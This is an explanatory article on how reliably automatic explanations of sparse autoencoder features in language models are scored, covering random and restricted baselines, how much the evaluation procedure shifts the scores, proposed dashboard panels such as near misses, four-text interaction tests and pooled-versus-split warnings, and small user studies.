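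The scans can find triggers that a dashboard doesn't show. Feature 8800 in layer 6 responds to "endforeach", a word that closes a loop in some programming languages. In an earlier trial, the agent inserted tokens into six short templates, and "endforeach" produced the highest activation in five of them and the second highest in the sixth. Its activation ranged from 23.4 to 32.5. None of the feature's activation examples on Neuronpedia contained the word.

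Liu and colleagues caution that "endforeach" may well occur in Neuronpedia's corpus, since they know only that it isn't in the available examples. They also don't report a finished explanation for this feature, so the word could be its main trigger or one of many. Someone who had labelled the feature from those examples would at least have a strong new case to explain.

Scanning one token at a time misses features that depend on context. None of the 255,994 tokens activated feature 3450 in layer 18 on its own. When the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". This worked only because the agent tried the right word, and a feature that needs a paragraph of context would be much harder to find.

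Another feature shows a weakness in the Input score. Feature 1830 in layer 18 had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, most of them with the English word "the". The scan found 22 other tokens, including "InThe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella", which mean "in the". The agent's most specific description was limited to Italian words of this kind, and it scored 100 percent for both coverage and boundary rejection even though it left out "the". The Input score measures whether texts that fit a description activate the feature and whether similar texts that don't fit leave it inactive, so a description can get a perfect score while omitting most of the feature's activity. A detection test on a random sample of activations would reveal the omission.

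### Can random features pass?

A score is more convincing if it is low for features that shouldn't have a meaning. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAE features often score nearly as high for a language model with random weights as for a trained one.

The explanations may still be correct. A random model receives the same text as a trained one and maps each distinct token to a different vector. Its random layers scramble these vectors but don't necessarily erase the differences between them, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "bomb", and "the word bomb" can be an accurate label for it. However, the experiment shows that a high score is not evidence that the model has learned the concept.

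Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They trained three versions, each restricting either the features' directions d or their input weights w:

- The frozen decoder has random directions d that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
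- The frozen encoder has random input weights w that never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each version of the SAE, using up to 15 top activating passages per feature. It then used each description to judge whether the feature activated on each of 100 passages, of which 50 activated it at various strengths and 50 were random ones that didn't. For an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.87 with the soft-frozen decoder (the body of the paper gives 0.88). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

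The test depends on when a feature fires, and therefore on its input weights. The soft-frozen version trains those weights without restriction, so its 0.87 is not a score for random features. The frozen encoder's features do fire along random directions, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a reason for caution, because it means that some random directions get respectable explanations, as they did in BERT.

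The soft-frozen directions also have more freedom than "frozen" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point u can be

d = 0.8·u + 0.6·v

where v is any direction at right angles to u. Training can therefore give d a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting point. This rules out close matches, but partial matches of 0.6 may be enough to make a feature useful.

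The restricted SAEs don't fully match the trained ones on other tests either. With three training runs per version, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 at identifying a concept from a single feature, and in 20 of 30 at changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. The researchers scored explanations in only one run, so we don't know how much the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would vary across runs. The gap is also hard to interpret because testing on random inactive passages barely penalises labels that are too broad, so two SAEs with very different sensitivity could get similar scores.

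Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each test. The restricted versions are a better baseline than chance. An accuracy of 0.90 is far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only slightly above a restricted version's 0.87.

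### How much the test itself changes the score

Even a good baseline helps only if repeating the test gives similar results. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much the scores moved. They varied the text collection, the random draw of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. They also compared three SAE designs, and ran all these tests on Pythia-160M and a larger language model, Apertus-8B.

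The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance, in percent:

| Model and score | Text collection | Draw of passages | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
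| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's full table. The main text gives somewhat different values for a few of them, such as 59 percent instead of 50 for the effect of the draw on simulation for Pythia. In both, the SAE design never accounts for more than 15 percent. When a paper reports a better score for a new design, the improvement may therefore come from the choice of text or passages.

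For one Pythia feature, five draws of passages led to five nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the explanations barely differed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the range to the passages used for scoring. The feature's detection score was 0.65 in all five draws.

The percentages may not carry over to other procedures. Across the five draws, the average simulation score for about 240 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. If the random variation in each feature's score were independent, an average over so many features would typically vary by only about 0.02. Something must have shifted the scores of many features together, and it might not affect a different implementation. Each correlation also uses less data than in the original method, because the paper's simulation prompt requests one number per passage instead of one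 per token.

Some score differences between text collections are also meaningful. A feature for legal terms, for example, may rightly score lower on computer code. But the Pile and C4 are both mostly general text, and van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialised features can't explain why the two collections' top-scoring features hardly overlapped.

To express how well a score separates features, they calculate the intraclass correlation:

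ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. For detection, the ICC was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the draw changed. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features after one draw may therefore get mostly different features after another draw.

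Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, with an ICC of 0.24 for Pythia and 0.27 for Apertus. This may reflect the implementation more than fuzzing in general. Pythia's average fuzzing score was between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little real difference between features to measure. By comparison, Paulo and colleagues' explanations had median fuzzing scores above 0.7.

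Scores from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Korznikov and colleagues and van der Ben and colleagues both tested BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token and asked a language model to pick out activating passages. The average score was 0.90 for Korznikov and colleagues and about 0.66 on the Pile for van der Ben and colleagues. The language models, judges, passages and scoring formulas all differed, so we can infer almost nothing from the gap about which SAE has clearer features.

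Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting a score, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They also want papers to report the text collection, how passages were chosen, the number of draws and the explainer. Repeating the evaluation shows how noisy the score is, but doesn't expose a mistake that every run shares. For example, with random inactive passages, the "American football" label would score close to 100 percent each time.

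## What would a better dashboard show?

Explanations of a feature can be wrong in very different ways and still get the same score. A dashboard could instead show the texts that would expose each mistake. Existing tools show some of this evidence, but other panels have only been proposed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a full set would help people label a language model's features more accurately.

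### What current tools offer

By late 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia could search over 50 million features and other directions. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the developers say they added a box for testing new text to its feature pages because top examples "can be misleading". They called it "a weak form of red teaming", meaning an attempt to break a claim, and suggested that a language model could help visitors write the test texts.

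A text box helps only readers who already doubt the label. There is good reason to doubt Neuronpedia's label for feature 84955 in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. The explanation is "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects", but the feature has no known activations in about 122 million tokens of chat, and none of its ten promoted tokens, such as " Resolved" and "tidy", relates to dashboards. A better page would withhold such an explanation, or at least state the explainer's input. For Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* explanations, the input is 24 tokens around each maximum activation and ten promoted tokens.

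Other tools help people find features rather than check them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps features and their explanations. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) acknowledges that such exploration depends heavily on the quality of the automatic explanations, so a mislabelled feature will appear among the wrong neighbours.

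Researchers also still use top examples to judge whether features are meaningful. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two language models rate the coherence of dashboards that contained only a feature's 15 top passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, but two judges shown the same unrepresentative passages can easily agree on a wrong label.

### Six panels

| Panel | Mistake it would expose | Extra computing | Evidence so far |
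|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples from every activation range, with counts | The label fits only strong activations | Almost none | Tested with language models as readers |
| Separate results for each dataset and kind of text | The label depends on the collection | One model run per added dataset, shared by all features | Proposal; the BERT study shows the need for it |
| Near misses that don't activate the feature | The label is too broad | A language model's time, plus a short run per feature | Tested in automatic scores; a related design tested with people on images |
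| Four-text test | "A and B" for a feature that adds A and B | 64 short texts per pair of properties | Proposal |
| Pooled-against-split warning | A word seems preferred because of where it appears | Stored totals for each word and context | Proposal |
| Downstream features and effects | The label predicts the wrong output | Dataset averages, plus runs with the feature changed | One small test with a language model |

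A program can collect random examples from each activation range during the run that finds the top examples. It stores the first ten activations in the range, and then the nth activation replaces a random stored one with probability 10/n. Every activation in the range then has the same chance of appearing on the page. The page should also show how many activations each example represents. If 900 of a feature's activations fall in the lowest range, each of the ten examples there represents 90. Even if all ten examples fit the label, up to 26 percent of the range might not, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 examples, that limit falls to just under 10 percent.

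*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lets readers choose which range of activations to view. One feature's strongest activations in news articles were all about the Space Shuttle, while weaker ones included a person "shuttled" from somewhere and the USS Enterprise. The researchers took the Enterprise to be the aircraft carrier, but the snippet reads "like something from the uss enterprise", which sounds more like *Star Trek*. Users asked to see whole articles, which would settle such questions.

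**Datasets and contexts.** A better dashboard would show a separate list of top examples, density and maximum activation for each dataset, all on one scale. SAEfarer does something similar for the classes of a news classifier, tabulating the true and predicted topics of the articles that activate a feature. It also plots the classifier's average probability for each topic at each activation level, so a reader can see whether a "sports" feature accompanies sports predictions only when it is strongly active. Kerrigan and colleagues note that these are correlations and don't show that the feature caused the prediction.

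**Near misses.** *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) plots a feature's sampled texts by how they rank on activation and on similarity in meaning to the feature's label. Texts with high activation and low similarity suggest that the label leaves something out. For a feature labelled as about plants, one such text used "plant" to mean a factory. Texts with high similarity and low activation suggest that the label is too broad, but the plot can show these only if the sample includes texts that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

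A language model can write the near misses, and the page could show them beside the activating examples, as Tian and colleagues do. EleutherAI's lower estimate for explaining a feature is under a tenth of a cent, and writing a few near misses should cost about the same. People can also find them by hand. In one of Li and colleagues' demonstrations, a user found that a feature active on Harry Potter didn't respond to Hercules or Sun Wukong, and concluded that it represented characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general.

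A test box should load the whole passage around an example. Kerrigan and colleagues found that pasting a snippet into their test box might not reproduce the original activation, because words outside the snippet had influenced it. A reader could easily mistake the different result for evidence against the label.

A **downstream effects** panel would list the later features that a feature influences, since this information helped a language model choose between lookalike features in a small test by Anthropic. It should also show the effect of changing the feature in each of several contexts, because an average can hide effects in opposite directions. A steering experiment on Neuronpedia takes about ten seconds, or longer when its processors are busy, so a site would probably run these on request.

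### Four texts for "A and B"

Suppose that a feature's top examples suggest "the price of animals". It may require both properties or, like the A + B feature, simply add them. Four matched sentences can tell these apart:

| Text | Activation if the feature adds | Activation if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| "The lamp by the door is fairly old." | 0 | 0 |
| "The lamp by the door is forty dollars." | 1 | 0 |
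| "The dog by the door is fairly old." | 1 | 0 |
| "The dog by the door is forty dollars." | 2 | 2 |

The interaction measures how much the two properties do together beyond what they do separately:

I = f(both) − f(price only) − f(animal only) + f(neither)

For the adding feature, I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the feature that needs both, I = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

The page should show all four activations (with neither property, each one alone, and both) as well as I. If the model subtracts 0.5 from the sum before the ReLU, I is also 0.5, even though either property alone still activates the feature. Activations of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would mean that either property is enough to activate the feature and that adding the other doesn't increase the activation.

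Showing values from before the ReLU would also help. If the sums are −2, 0, 0 and 2, the feature fires only on the sentence with both properties, but it could also fire on a sentence with a price and not the other property if a third property raised the sum.

One set of four sentences isn't enough, because the feature might respond to the word "dog" or "dollars" rather than to animals or prices in general. Other sets should use different animals, currencies and sentence structures. They should also vary whether the animal or the price comes first, because in a left-to-right model the activation on "dog" can't depend on a price that comes later. A researcher should decide beforehand whether to record the highest activation anywhere in the sentence or the activation on a token that all four share, such as the full stop.

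Repetition also reduces noise. A shift that affects all four sentences equally cancels out of I, which is why they need to match. But suppose that wording also moves each activation independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of I in one set is then

0.5 · √4 = 1

so a true value of 0 could easily look like 2. Averaging over 16 sets reduces the standard error to 1/√16 = 0.25, provided that the sets really differ. Sixteen copies of one sentence with different prices would repeat the same accident of wording.

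A result of 0, 0, 0 and 2 still fits two labels, "the price of an animal" and "an animal and a price in the same text," because sentences that mention both tend to be about selling the animal. A fifth text, "The dog is asleep by the door, and the lamp is forty dollars," can distinguish them. A feature for the price of an animal should stay inactive on this text, while a feature for any text with both an animal and a price should fire.

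The 64 sentences in 16 sets contain roughly 600 tokens, compared with 4.7 million in the Neuronpedia data that Li and colleagues used. Researchers could run the test now, since *SAGE* (2025) already retrieves measured activations for new sentences through Neuronpedia's interface. Choosing A and B is harder, because the test can reject a proposed pair of properties, but someone has to think of them first.

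### A warning when pooled and split results disagree

A dashboard that ranks words by average activation could check automatically for Simpson's paradox. For each word, the program would calculate

effect = mean activation on the word − mean activation on the comparison words

once for all text together and once within each context. For X compared with Y in the earlier example, the effect is −3.8 in the pooled text and +1 in both code and prose. The proposed procedure is:

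1. Choose the contexts before looking at any activations.
2. Record the number of uses, mean and variance for each word in each context.
3. Report "not enough data" if the word or its comparison has fewer than 30 uses in any context.
4. Divide each effect by its standard error to get z, and set a threshold for z that allows for the number of comparisons.
5. Issue a warning if the pooled effect passes the threshold and the effect in every context passes it with the opposite sign.

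If a word's effect is positive in some contexts and negative in others, the dashboard should show that the effect depends on context.

The reversal in the example would fail both the minimum count and the corrected threshold. X has only ten uses in code. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error there is √(1/10 + 1/90) = 0.33, which gives z = 3. For 1,000 words with three effects each, the simplest correction divides the usual 5 percent error rate by 3,000 and requires z to exceed about 4.3 in size. With three times as much text, X would have 30 uses in code and z would be 5.2, so the program would issue the warning.

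Without the correction, false warnings would be common. Suppose no word has an effect within either context, but the mix of contexts gives every word a large pooled effect. The chance that both context effects pass the ordinary threshold in the direction opposite to the pooled effect is 0.025², or about 0.06 percent. Over 1,000 words and 16,384 features, that would produce roughly 10,000 false warnings. The calculation also treats every use of a word as independent, but 50 uses in one document shouldn't count as 50 observations, so counting documents would be safer.

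The choice of groups can hide a real reversal. If the program split the text by language, it would leave code and prose mixed within English, and X would still seem weaker than Y. Splitting the text into 20 topics could also hide the reversal, because 300 uses of X would average 15 per topic, below the minimum.

The grouping can also create a warning, for example if a classifier treats X as a sign of code. Giving the classifier only the text before X would reduce this risk. Trying many groupings until one produces a reversal adds comparisons that the correction for multiple testing also has to count.

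The warning can't show whether the pooled or the split result answers the reader's question, but it could link to an experiment that swaps the two words in the same passages. The check itself needs no extra model runs. It requires storing a sum and a sum of squares for each combination of feature, word and context, or about 66 million numbers for 16,384 features, 1,000 words and two contexts.

### Decomposing activation patterns

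*Activation Pattern SVD*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing top examples with a summary of all of a feature's activations. The proposal is a thought experiment that its author had not tried.

The method starts with a table A that has a row for each text and a column for each feature. Each entry is the feature's activation on the last token of the text. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the table as

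A = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of U is a "prototype", a pattern of activation across the texts. Σ gives the size of each prototype's contribution, and V gives its weight in each feature. Keeping only the k prototypes with the largest contributions approximates every feature as a weighted sum of those k, so a researcher would have fewer patterns to interpret.

This could help with the A + B feature if the SAE also had one feature for prices and another for animals. The column for A + B would be the sum of the other two, so the decomposition would need only two prototypes for all three features. If the table contained only the A + B feature, its single prototype would be the feature's own activation pattern, and the researcher would learn nothing new.

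Commenters on the post raised three objections:

- **Sparsity.** A few prototypes can summarise a table well only if its columns overlap a great deal, and sparse features may not. If 1,000 features each fired equally strongly on one text of their own, 100 prototypes would capture only 10 percent of the squared activation.
- **Lost token information.** The table records how strongly features fire, but not which words they fire on. Two unrelated texts that activate the same features equally have identical rows, so the decomposition can't distinguish them.
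- **Dense components.** Prototypes may be active on a large share of texts and hard to interpret. Suppose that one feature fires at 1 on texts 1 and 2, and another at 1 on texts 2 and 3. The prototypes are (0.41, 0.82, 0.41) and (0.71, 0, −0.71), so one is active on all three texts and the other has a negative value, which no SAE feature can have.

The last objection is worth taking seriously because SAE features that fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens are already difficult to interpret from their activation patterns (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). A commenter suggested using sparse or non-negative matrices instead, which would at least avoid negative activations.

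The post also conjectures that the distance between two features' coefficients approximates their Jaccard distance, the share of texts activating either feature that activate only one of them. This can't hold in general. If all activations are 0 or 1 and the method keeps every prototype, two features that each fire on only one text, a different one for each, are √2 (about 1.4) apart. Two features that each fire on 1,000 texts and share 990 are √20 (about 4.5) apart. The Jaccard distances for these pairs are 1 and about 0.02, so the two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders.

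A table of 36,864 texts and 16,384 features takes only about 2.4 gigabytes, so computing is less of an obstacle than the author fears. The greater difficulty is that someone still has to interpret the prototypes. Reading only the texts on which each prototype is strongest would bring back the problem the method was meant to solve.

### Do richer displays improve people's judgements?

The best evidence comes from images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit in an image classifier. Participants were right 73 percent of the time when they had one top photograph as a guide, and 91 percent when they had the nine strongest and nine weakest. Experts did no better than other participants. However, each question paired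 a photograph that activated the unit very strongly with one that activated it very weakly, so the study didn't test near misses.

Some of the improvement may also come from guessing by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test but replaced the top images with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for one model and 53.6 percent for another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakest images. For an SAE feature, the weakest examples would be ordinary texts on which it is inactive, and these would be little help in deciding what its label should exclude.

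People's confidence is a poor measure of success. In Colin and colleagues' main study, participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, an image model, but they were worst at predicting where those features would fire in a new image and agreed least on how to describe them.

Studies of text dashboards have focused on usability, but a tool can be pleasant to use and still lead people to the wrong label. Five PhD students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a score considered "good". Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students to evaluate ConceptViz's views and workflow.

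*SAEExplainer* reports a test of explanations that is closer to what a dashboard study would need. Three annotators read an explanation of a feature, then chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. With explanations from a rival method, Activation Oracles, they averaged 31.67 correct answers out of 50, or 63 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. They did better with explanations from SAEExplainer.

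Researchers could use the same task to compare an ordinary dashboard with a richer one. They would assign people to one version at random and include weak activations among the test texts. Detecting an improvement from 65 to 75 percent correct would take about

16 · 0.7 · 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 340

judgements per version, if they were independent. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) needed 25 minutes on average to interpret two image features and predict their activations. At that pace, with ten judgements per feature, each version would need about seven hours of people's time. Judgements by one person or about one feature aren't independent, so a real study would need several times as many, but it would still be small next to the cost of mislabelling features on a site with millions of them.
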